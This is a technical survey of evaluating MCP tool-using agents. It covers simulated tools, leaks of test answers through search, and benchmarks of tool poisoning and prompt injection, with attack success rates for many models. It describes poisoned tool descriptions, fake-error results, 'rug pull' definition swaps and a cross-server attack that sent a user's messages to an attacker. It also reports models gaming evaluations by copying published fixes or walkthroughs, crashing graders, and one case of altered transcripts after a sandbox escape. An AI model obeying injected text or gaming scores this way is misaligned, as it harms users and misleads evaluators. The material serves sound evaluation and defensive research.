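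A more useful test compared results on 158 tasks with real tools, with tools simulated by GPT-4o and with tools simulated by MirrorAPI. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with real tools, while scores with GPT-4o's simulation were much lower. The researchers had removed tasks with broken tools, so the result applies only to tools that work.

MirrorAPI's training data left out temporary outages, and Guo and colleagues state that they did not address connection problems. *ToolOmni* (2026), which uses MirrorAPI when it has no recorded response, describes it as reproducing the errors of real environments, including timeouts, but the training data gives little reason to expect this.

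### Simulators that lose track of changes

Later work found that language models simulate tools poorly when a call changes data. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the current data, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and the changes to the data. The 400 test cases came from 167 simulated environments. The models were almost always right when a call changed nothing, but when it changed something, they predicted the new data correctly only 10% to 23% of the time.

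The mistake often didn't show in the reply. In cases with at least three changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. In Mei Davis's task, such a simulator could report a refund of $54.04 without marking the water bottle as returned. The tested model would have no reason to suspect an error, but a scorer that checks the database would fail the model.

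These figures probably make simulators look worse than they are. In the main test, the models ran without extended reasoning, and their answers had to match exactly, even where the data included a time that no model could have predicted. However, the models could read the tool's code, while StableToolBench's simulator had only documentation and examples.

*Gecko* (2026) tries to fix such problems by checking the arguments of each call and tracking the task's state. In a test, its checks caught every syntactic error but only 63% to 71% of semantic errors, depending on which model did the checking. A simulator that accepts an invalid call gives the tested model credit for a call the real service would reject.

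### Rewriting tools as ordinary code

Code keeps track of data better than a language model simulator does. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes such simulators as prone to invented results and inconsistent data, and converts real MCP servers into Python functions instead. The functions return consistent results but may still differ from the real service. In tests by *MCP-Persona* (2026), a baseline simulation matched real tools with an F1 score of only 53.3% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). It often rejected valid requests by applying rules the real tools did not have, and replaced their specific error messages with generic ones.

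MultiVerse shows how much work careful simulation takes. An engineering team rebuilt 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, as 809 tools with their own databases. Each task starts from a fixed state, and the same calls always give the same results. The code passes about 33,000 automated tests, and a second company checked the services independently.

The copies are still incomplete. The simulated Google Docs supports 5 of the real service's 40 types of batch update, although no task needs the missing ones. Yang and colleagues compared only Google Calendar with recordings from live accounts and built the other services from documentation. If the documentation is wrong, a copy will be wrong in the same way, and automated tests based on that documentation won't reveal the error.

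### Which servers a benchmark leaves out

Some benchmarks keep real servers but choose ones that are easy to fix in place. Two of them made quite different choices:

| | LiveMCPBench | MCP-AgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | 5,588 server configurations | 369 servers |
| Final selection | 70 servers, 527 tools | 33 servers, 188 tools |
| Tasks | 95 | 600 |
| Excluded | Servers that need access keys; low-quality servers | Unstable servers; servers that keep state; servers that don't work mainly with text |

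*LiveMCPBench* packages its servers in a Docker container, so other researchers can run them without setting up dozens of accounts. This excludes many of the most useful business services, which require accounts, so a model's score is little evidence of how well it handles them. The container fixes only the servers' code. Many tasks require news, share prices or other current information, which the servers still fetch from the internet.

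*MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes only stateless servers, which don't need to remember anything between tasks. This prevents leftover records, but it also excludes tasks like Mei Davis's return, where the model has to change something. The reference answers to time-sensitive questions date from the benchmark's creation, so some may now be out of date.

Both selections favour servers that work reliably, which may be unusual. In the random sample in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), servers that never started were the largest excluded group, nearly three times as common as servers that needed credentials. Leaving out broken servers is sensible for testing models, but the results are then weak evidence of how an agent would cope with servers picked at random.

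### Live tools or frozen tools

The main argument for live tools is realism. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) argues that purely simulated benchmarks omit many of the difficulties of using real tools in unpredictable environments. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) uses only real MCP servers for a similar reason. Real services have undocumented rules, strange error messages and periods of slow response, and a model that can't handle them will work poorly for its users.

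Yang and colleagues accept that MultiVerse does not reproduce undocumented behaviour, but argue that scores from services that change cannot be compared over time. They also point out practical obstacles to using live accounts. An email address in a task may already belong to someone, the evaluator has to restore linked records across several services after each run, and abuse protections may block automated accounts.

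Evaluators can still test how well models recover from errors when tools are frozen, by adding the same artificial errors for every model. MultiVerse's developers built a feature to do this but removed it from the evaluation code without testing it, partly because it would have added noise to the scores.

Frozen tools are better for comparing models or measuring progress, since a difference in scores should then come from the models. Live tools are better for deciding whether an agent is ready to use a particular service. Evaluators can also combine the two, as Cheng and colleagues did when they used recorded and simulated responses for their main results and repeated part of the evaluation with live services to check those results. Such a check should include several models, because a simulation could give a realistic average score and still rank the models incorrectly.

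### What a run should record

Whichever method evaluators choose, other people need to know what the model was connected to. The table lists what evaluators should record for a run with tool servers and compares it with the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not cover tool-using agents.

| What to record | In the Network's guidance? |
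|---|---|
| Model version, provider and settings | Yes |
| Exact version of the harness and any changes to it | Yes |
| Each server's name, version and source; its lock file and container digest; the address actually reached | No |
| MCP version, server instructions and full tool definitions, with hashes from before and after the run | No |
| Account permissions, without the keys themselves | No |
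| Every request and response, the time of each, and the text that the model received | Partly, under full logs |
| Whether each response was live, recorded or simulated; the versions of the recording and simulator; the hit rate for each model | No |
| Starting data and the method for resetting it | No |
| Date and time zone given to the model, region, time limits, computing resources and number of parallel tasks | Partly, under relevant settings |
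| Failed calls, retries, reruns and the rule for excluding a run | Partly, under full logs |
| Rules for approving tool calls and answering a server's requests for information | Partly, under relevant settings |

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist sets out practices for building benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues report that MultiVerse meets 28 of the 33 items that apply to it. Even a well-designed benchmark needs a separate record for each run, because two teams can run it with different servers or settings.

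Evaluators may be unable to publish everything in the table, since logs can contain private data or unpublished test questions. They can keep the full record private and publish a hash of it. If someone later questions the score, the evaluators can show the record to an auditor, who can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the record since the hash was published.

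## Test answers and test questions that leak through tools

An evaluator can keep every tool unchanged and still get a misleading score if one of the tools gives the model the answers. A search engine may return a page that lists a benchmark's questions with their solutions, and a code repository may contain the fix that the model is supposed to write. Tools can also leak private test questions, because a model that searches for help with a question sends part of it to whoever runs the search server.

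### Answers that come in through search

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named the problem of test answers reaching an agent through its search tool. Search-time contamination occurs when a search returns clues to an answer that derive from the test itself. The team at Scale AI, a data company, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three public benchmarks, logged the web addresses the agents retrieved, and then looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

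On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the test for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different answer in a copy of HLE, and submitted the one from the copy.

The affected questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller:

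inflation = ℓ × (a − b)

Here ℓ is the share of questions for which a tool exposes the answer, a is the model's accuracy on those questions with the answer available, and b is its accuracy on them without it. If the 15% means percentage points, HLE scores rose by about half a point (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5). The true effect may be larger, because the check only recognised Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved such pages, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read them. Contamination therefore depends on the tool as well as the model.

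In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six medical benchmarks. They had a language model judge whether each page the agent retrieved revealed the answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share with the answer exposed |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
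| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, on the HLE subset. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where the search returned no links to benchmark material (20.8%). But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and the detector found exposed answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. On MedMCQA, scores were higher on the questions without such links than overall. One possible reason is that agents search longer on hard questions, which gives them more chances to find a leak.

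Frequent exposure to leaked answers doesn't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much to its score.

### Published solutions to coding and security tasks

Agents that can run commands can find answers without a search tool. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes cases that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found in its old evaluation logs. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, some models downloaded published walkthroughs and copied the secret string that proves a puzzle has been solved. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix bugs from real software projects, a model fetched or installed a newer version of the software and read how its developers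 had fixed the bug.

These cases were rare, accounting for at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs, although CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. The highest rate CAISI found, 4.8%, came from a test in which models had to exploit a specific software flaw but instead crashed the server with a generic attack. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming. This attack doesn't reveal the answer, so blocking the model's access to information wouldn't prevent it.

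Newer models have produced far higher figures. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another set of real software bugs. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's version history, which came with the task. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

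The model seems not to have needed most of the fixes it looked up. It retrieved a fix in about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell only 14 points when access was restricted, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks unaided. This estimate is rough because the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web.

Even so, the leak distorted comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led the older Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points without it. More than half of the apparent progress therefore came from open access, which let the newer model look up fixes. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but the study found that Composer had the largest drop of all, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

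The trend has since reversed, at least in one set of runs. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the log showed that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. The table gives the share of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

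| Developer | Earlier model | Next model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the decline came from models no longer reading fixes in the version history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better alignment, because they didn't standardise access to the history or the internet, and the latest models may have had less opportunity to cheat.

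### Why a repeatable score can be invalid

If a task's container image includes the future fix in its version history, an evaluator who pins the image by its digest also pins the leak. The model can find the fix on every run, the scores barely vary, and another laboratory using the same image gets the same result. The evaluation is repeatable and reproducible in ACM's sense, but the score partly measures whether the model looks in the history. Recorded search results can preserve a leak too, because a recording that contains an answer page returns it to every later model that makes the same search. Replication is more likely to expose the problem, since a new set of bugs with no published fixes would produce a lower score.

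Whether a lookup is cheating depends on what the score is meant to measure. A programmer would be glad if an agent found an existing fix online. But a benchmark built from old bugs is meant to estimate how well an agent would fix new ones, which have no published fix to find.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) tests whether a leak determines the result by comparing runs in which the agent receives the correct value with matched runs in which it receives an incorrect one. If the score rises only with the correct value, the agent is using what it was given. An agent that solves the problem independently should be less affected by which value it receives.

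*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that this kind of contamination is specific to a particular run. A benchmark's developers can't certify that it is free of leaks, because leaks depend on the tools each evaluator provides and how each model uses them. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It discovered the difference from other evaluators' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either set-up.

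### Questions that go out

The model decides what to put in a tool call, and for a search tool the obvious choice is the question itself.

Rewording a test question or splitting it across several queries may not hide it from the server's operator. Suppose a private chemistry test asks which catalyst a certain company used in a process it patented in 1987. The model searches for the company's patents, then for the process, then for catalysts that suit it. No single query contains the question, but the operator receives all three in order and could easily reconstruct it. Each request also includes the client's name, which may reveal that the queries come from a test.

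In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with company documents instead of test questions. Their 1,001 tasks require an agent to combine private files with web searches. A second model sees only the web queries and tries to infer what the agent is researching and what the files say. When the agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the second model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs.

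Test questions may leak more readily than the private company facts in Gurung and colleagues' tasks, because the agent is searching about the questions themselves, whereas the private facts only come up along the way. However, the researchers designed those tasks to encourage leaks.

Instructing the agents to protect private information had inconsistent effects. Training them worked better, cutting the rate to 6.5% while raising task accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%. But evaluators can't train the model this way, because they have to test it as it is.

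An operator that keeps the queries could publish them or use them to train a model, and a breach could expose them. The queries usually lack the reference answer, but someone who has the question can often work out the answer. If the question and answer then appear online, a model in a later evaluation can find them by searching. None of these studies traces a private question through all these steps, so it is unclear how often this happens.

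### What each remedy covers

| Remedy | Answers coming in | Questions going out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | Removes known sources | No protection, because the search provider still receives the query |
| Dated search index | Removes pages from after a cutoff date | Protects only if the evaluator hosts the index |
| Transcript review | Finds leaks after the run | Shows what the model sent but can't retrieve it |
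| Marker strings | Help to identify copies that keep the marker | Little protection, because queries rarely include the marker |
| Private tasks | Keep answers offline until someone publishes them | No protection once the model sends a question to a tool |
| Data-retention agreement | No protection | Limits what the provider may keep |

**Domain blocklists.** A blocklist covers only the sites the evaluator thought of. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a coding agent that looked for reference solutions in web archives, on the code-hosting site Bitbucket and in package registries. Registries are hard to block because agents need them to install software. Cursor's restricted set-up left them open, although CAISI had seen a model use one to get a newer version of a program that already contained the fix. Some of the lower scores Cursor found with this set-up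 may therefore still include retrieved fixes.

Luo and colleagues ran into the same problem when they repaired individual tasks. In one task, three models had found the same robot description in different repositories, so blocking any one address would not have solved the problem. The team cut off internet access, and only one of nine new attempts passed. In another task, the team removed the solution from the version history and confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven new attempts read it. After any repair, evaluators should therefore run new attempts as well as replay the original exploit.

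**Dated search indexes.** Limiting a search to pages from before the test's publication should exclude copies of its answers, but ordinary search engines filter by date badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages related to about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes, limiting results to pages from before each question opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*). At least one page directly revealed the outcome for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had an old publication date but newer text, some had current headlines in a sidebar, and some displayed the wrong date. Others revealed the outcome by what they left out, such as a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

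These pages made a model look much better at forecasting. On 93 questions with a revealing page, its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong or direct leaks. A perfect Brier score is 0, and always guessing 50% gives 0.25.

Stricter filters reduce leaks but don't stop them all. In *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark that filters search results by date, 137 of 10,000 retained results (1.37%) stated a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks were independent, an agent that read 20 results would see at least one leak about 24% of the time (1 − 0.9863²⁰), though not every leak would reveal an answer. A frozen copy of the web on the evaluator's own machine gives more control and keeps the queries private.

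People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so CAISI uses language models to review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that several reviewer models receive the transcript, the task's intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked each reported success.

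Reviewers miss some leaks. On Medbullets, the detector that Wang and colleagues used found 83.3% of the exposed answers and raised no false alarms. Commercial research agents often provide only a summary and a list of sources, so reviewers have less to check. A transcript can also be unreliable if the model has escaped its sandbox. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

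Evaluators also have to decide how to score a contaminated run. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding it or marking it as a failure. Marking it as a failure deters rule-breaking but may understate ability, since Opus 4.8 Max could apparently have solved most of the tasks it looked up. Rerunning the task with the leak closed measures ability better.

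Many benchmarks include a unique string, often called a canary, so that developers can find copies and exclude them from training data. A search filter could look for the same string, but Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed.

*CapBencher* proposes a way to detect leaks that doesn't depend on a marker. Each question has several logically correct answers, but the benchmark accepts only one, chosen at random. With two equally likely answers per question, even a perfect model should score about 50%, so a much higher score indicates a leak. A weak model could still gain from many leaked answers without reaching 50%.

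Keeping a test unpublished stops models from finding it online, but its source material may still be public. If private questions are based on published medical cases, for example, an agent could still find the case reports. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a score. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks and keeping the rest private.

A tool provider can promise to delete queries or not to train on them, but the promise binds only that provider. An MCP search server may pass each query to a separate search engine with its own terms. The evaluator also can't easily verify that the provider has deleted the queries. An agreement with the model's developer covers the prompts sent to the model, but not necessarily the queries the model sends to other companies' tools. An evaluator who needs both secrecy and live search can use the private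 questions with local tools only, and test live search on public questions.

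## Tool descriptions and results that manipulate the model

A tool server can include instructions in its tool descriptions or results that lead the model to do something other than the evaluator's task. If the model follows them as though its user had given them, this is prompt injection. A leaked answer is different because it gives the model extra information without changing the task.

### Why models follow a server's text

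A model reads the evaluator's prompt, the customer's messages, the tool definitions and the tool results as one long text. The harness labels each part, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. This training makes a model less likely to obey a hostile tool result, but the model may still do so.

Models can't ignore all instructions from servers, because legitimate tool definitions contain many. The description of the shop's return tool includes an instruction to ask the customer to confirm first, and a good model follows it. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested a scanner that searches tool descriptions for instructions and other warning signs. The scanner missed 25 of 45 attack scenarios and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they recommended a neighbouring tool. Helpful and malicious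 instructions can look alike, and MCP has no field that marks which ones the model should obey.

An attack's success also depends on where its text appears. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The researchers suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the latest text the model has read. A description is one of many, and the model tends to ignore a command in it that doesn't specify when it applies.

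### Poisoned definitions

A poisoned tool definition reaches the model in the reply to `tools/list`, before the model starts the task. The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the description can contain a rule about how to use other tools.

Suppose an evaluator connects a currency converter alongside Mei Davis's shop, and the converter's description includes a false rule about which payment method refunds must use. The model returns the right water bottle but sends the refund to the wrong account. The database check fails, so the score is 0. In the transcript, the error looks like a careless mistake in a call to a trusted tool. The evaluator can find the cause only in the saved tool definitions.

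A tool definition can also raise a score. If the definition on the shop's server included advice to compare both refunds before acting, more models would probably pass, and the evaluator would credit them with an idea that came from the server's author.

### Injected results

Injected instructions in a tool result reach the model in the middle of a task. The server's operator may have written them, or a non-malicious server may have passed on a web page or product review that contains them. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests several disguises. Some results look like a new message from the user, some like an error that the model can fix only by taking an extra step, and some like a notice that another tool has replaced the one it called. Fake errors are hard to resist because models need to act on real ones.

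Suppose a product review in the shop contains an instruction to cancel a different order, and the model obeys. Anyone who reads only the list of calls will conclude that the model cancels orders without permission. If the model notices the instruction and stops work, Mei Davis doesn't get her refund, and the model scores 0 because it was cautious. In both cases, if the harness saves full results, the instruction appears in the log just before the model changes its behavior.

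### Definitions that change after approval

A server can offer harmless tool definitions while an evaluator reviews it and replace them later. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) notes that the security company Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and counts it as a form of tool poisoning. The new definitions arrive when the harness next fetches the tool list, possibly partway through a run. Comparing hashes of the definitions will reveal the change, but a policy that approves tools by name will let the altered tool through.

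The altered text doesn't need to look hostile. Suppose the harness also connects to an archive of old orders:

| Tool | Description on Monday | Description on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` (shop) | Look up an order. | Look up an order. |
| `search_orders` (archive) | Search orders from before 2024. | The fastest and most complete way to find any order. |

On Monday the model calls `get_order`, finds the water bottle and processes the return. On Thursday it calls `search_orders`, which doesn't include recent orders. The model apologises, Mei Davis ends the conversation, and the score falls from 1 to 0. Every call is valid, no tool reports an error, and both servers run the same code on both days. The archive's author may simply have wanted more people to use it. To confirm the cause, the evaluator can run the task several times with each description.

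MSB includes attacks of this kind, in which a malicious copy of a tool has a promotional sentence in its description. Zhang and colleagues paired the sentence with each of three other attacks that did the damage, and the three pairs had average success rates of 30% to 43%. The models must have chosen the promoted tool at least that often, since the second attack could work only after they had called it.

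### One server that redirects another's calls

In April 2025 Invariant Labs showed that changing one server's tool definition can affect how a model uses another server's tools. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the demonstration, in which a server offering a random fact of the day ran alongside a genuine WhatsApp server. The fact server later added rules about the WhatsApp tool to its own description, and the model sent the user's messages to an attacker's number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so a request for approval gave no protection. In an evaluation, the model would appear to leak private data on its own initiative.

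Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, and the connecting software may then decide which one the model gets. In 14 of their 45 scenarios, Shaikh and Montaruli gave a malicious tool the name of a legitimate one. Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, rejected the duplicate, so 250 tests ended before the model received any input. For five other frameworks, the researchers merged the two tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition, because the frameworks' own adapters would have failed or dropped one of the tools.

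Either outcome can distort a score. If the software rejects the duplicate and the run never starts, a harness may record a zero that has nothing to do with the model. If the call goes to the wrong server, a scorer that checks only the tool's name and arguments may give full marks for a return that was never processed, though τ-bench's database check would catch this.

The evaluation log needs to record both the tool's name and the server that answered each call. Shaikh and Montaruli had to combine their transcripts with the malicious server's log because several frameworks replace tool names with hashes.

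### MCPTox and its results

Wang and colleagues published MCPTox in August 2025 as the first benchmark of tool poisoning. They took 353 tools from 45 live MCP servers. Language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 used examples and each server's full tool list to draft ordinary user requests and poisoned tools. People then checked that one of the server's real tools could carry out the harmful step. The paper reports 1,348 cases in total, but the counts for its three types add up to 1,497.

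In each test, the model receives the server's real tool definitions, one poisoned definition and the user's request. An attack succeeds if the model calls a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned definition. The table shows average success rates for all 20 model settings.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | – | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 70.9% |
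| Phi-4 | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | – |
| Mistral | 8.3% | – |

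Attacks that changed a parameter in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, were the most successful, at 46.7% on average. Attacks that added an unwanted call succeeded 36.7% of the time if the user had asked for the poisoned tool's apparent function, and 26.7% if the request was only related to that function. Models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%.

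Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Reasoning made every Qwen3 model more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker, since the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B model, and the 235B model was less vulnerable than the 32B model.

### What MCPTox can miss

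MCPTox records the call that the model requests, and it counts an attack as successful even if the server would have rejected that call. It also counts a model as resistant if the model would obey the poisoned text only at a later step.

The measure also leaves out cases in which the model called the poisoned tool itself, which made up 18.9% of the failed attacks. Wang and colleagues excluded them because such calls are easier to detect. Some of the calls were probably unrelated to the attack, since a model asked for the time may well call a tool named `get_time`. Others show that the text influenced the model, so the success rate understates how often the text has an effect.

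Inspect Evals' *MCPTox*, a version for the Inspect harness, uses a language model to judge whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be wrong if a model's words don't match its actions. In tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, and in four of them the model correctly identified the prompt injection but then made the harmful call anyway. A judge that relied on what the model said would have recorded those four as refusals.

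*COPEX* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers 25 types of attack on MCP systems. For each type, it states whether Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the outcome or a fixed rule checked the record of the run, so readers can see which results depend on a model's judgment.

### Benchmarks that run the tools

MSB (October 2025) and the 2026 study by Shaikh and Montaruli both execute the model's tool calls. They also cover more attack routes than MCPTox, which tests only poisoned tool definitions.

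| | MCPTox | MSB | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,348 cases | 2,000 cases | 9,720 tests: 45 scenarios, 18 models, 12 set-ups |
| Evidence of success | The model requests the harmful call | The workspace has changed, for example a file | The model sends the harmful call, or the attacker's server receives a request |
| Average success rate | 36.5% | 40.4% | 22.9% |
| Least vulnerable model | Qwen3-14B without reasoning, 5.1% | Llama 3.1 8B, 19.7% | Claude Fable 5, 0.4% |
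| Most vulnerable model | o1-mini, 72.8% | DeepSeek-V3.1, 60.9% | Amazon Nova Pro, 49.7% |

The averages don't show a trend, because the attacks, the models and the definitions of success all differ. The definition of success matters a great deal. In the 2026 study, the planted secret reached the attacker's server in only 255 of the 9,215 tests with a verdict, or 2.8%. Many of the other successes were calls to dummy tools that recorded the request and did nothing else.

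MSB's results show that a model can resist one route and fail on another:

| Attack in MSB | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool description | 48.9% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Result that poses as the user | 0.3% | 63.9% | 45.7% |
| Result that poses as an error | 1.3% | 27.2% | 39.2% |
| Parameter that asks for unnecessary information | 98.8% | 98.8% | 76.5% |

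An example of the last kind is a national park lookup tool that has a parameter for the name of the language model. This leak matters in an evaluation, though most people wouldn't consider it serious, because a server that receives the model's name could give some models better results than others.

### Results for newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests on 22–24 July 2026. Their results are more relevant to current models than those from 2025:

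| Developer | Attack success rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
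| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Large 2, so these results don't support a general rule that better models are easier to attack. The scenarios came from published techniques, so some models' training may have included similar attacks.

DeepSeek-R1's low rate may not mean that it resists attacks, because the same model had one of the highest rates in MCPTox. A model that struggles to use tools can look safe in a test that requires it to send a harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models did without an attack, so their data can't show whether this explains the low rate.

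The framework mattered less than the model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The main exceptions had mechanical causes, such as Pydantic AI's rejection of duplicate names. *MCPSecBench* (2025) reports larger differences between Claude, OpenAI and Cursor, but it compared whole platforms, which may also use different models.

None of the 12 set-ups checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli reported this and related problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host should review tool calls, and LangChain replied that its library should pass on a server's text unchanged. In an evaluation, the harness is the host, so the evaluator has to arrange any checks.

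Developers' own tests also show low attack success rates for recent models. OpenAI measured an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in tool results and other content given to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

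### Planned attacks and contaminated evaluations

Researchers running a security benchmark know which text is hostile and measure how often the attacks succeed. Nobody is looking for attacks in an ordinary evaluation, so their effects are recorded only as part of the task score.

Suppose three models would each complete 70% of a benchmark's tasks with clean tools, but one server supplies a poisoned tool definition. The first model ignores the malicious instructions and still scores 70%. The second obeys them and fails 40% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The third recognises the attack and stops work on the same share of those tasks. The second and third models both score 42% (0.7 × 0.6), although only the second behaved unsafely. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to read the transcripts and rerun the affected tasks with a clean definition.

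Some refusals look like technical faults. In the 2026 study, at least 68 of Claude Fable 5's 540 tests ended because the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model wrote anything. Shaikh and Montaruli classed these tests as errors and left them out of the success rate. A harness that counted them as wrong answers would lower the score of the most resistant model in the study.

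It is unclear how often hostile text gets into ordinary evaluations. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of a random sample of 83 servers. That would be only four or five servers, and some may have been false alarms. A different scanner, built by Shaikh and Montaruli, flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

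### How much better resistance helps

Malicious instructions in tool descriptions and results have little effect on most benchmark scores if the model is highly resistant to them. If a poisoned server affects every task in a 500-task benchmark and the model obeys 0.4% of the time, about two tasks go wrong, which is less than the normal variation between runs. The security risk is greater because a single successful attack can leak an access key. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true chance may be much lower because a model that resists a particular text once will probably resist it again.

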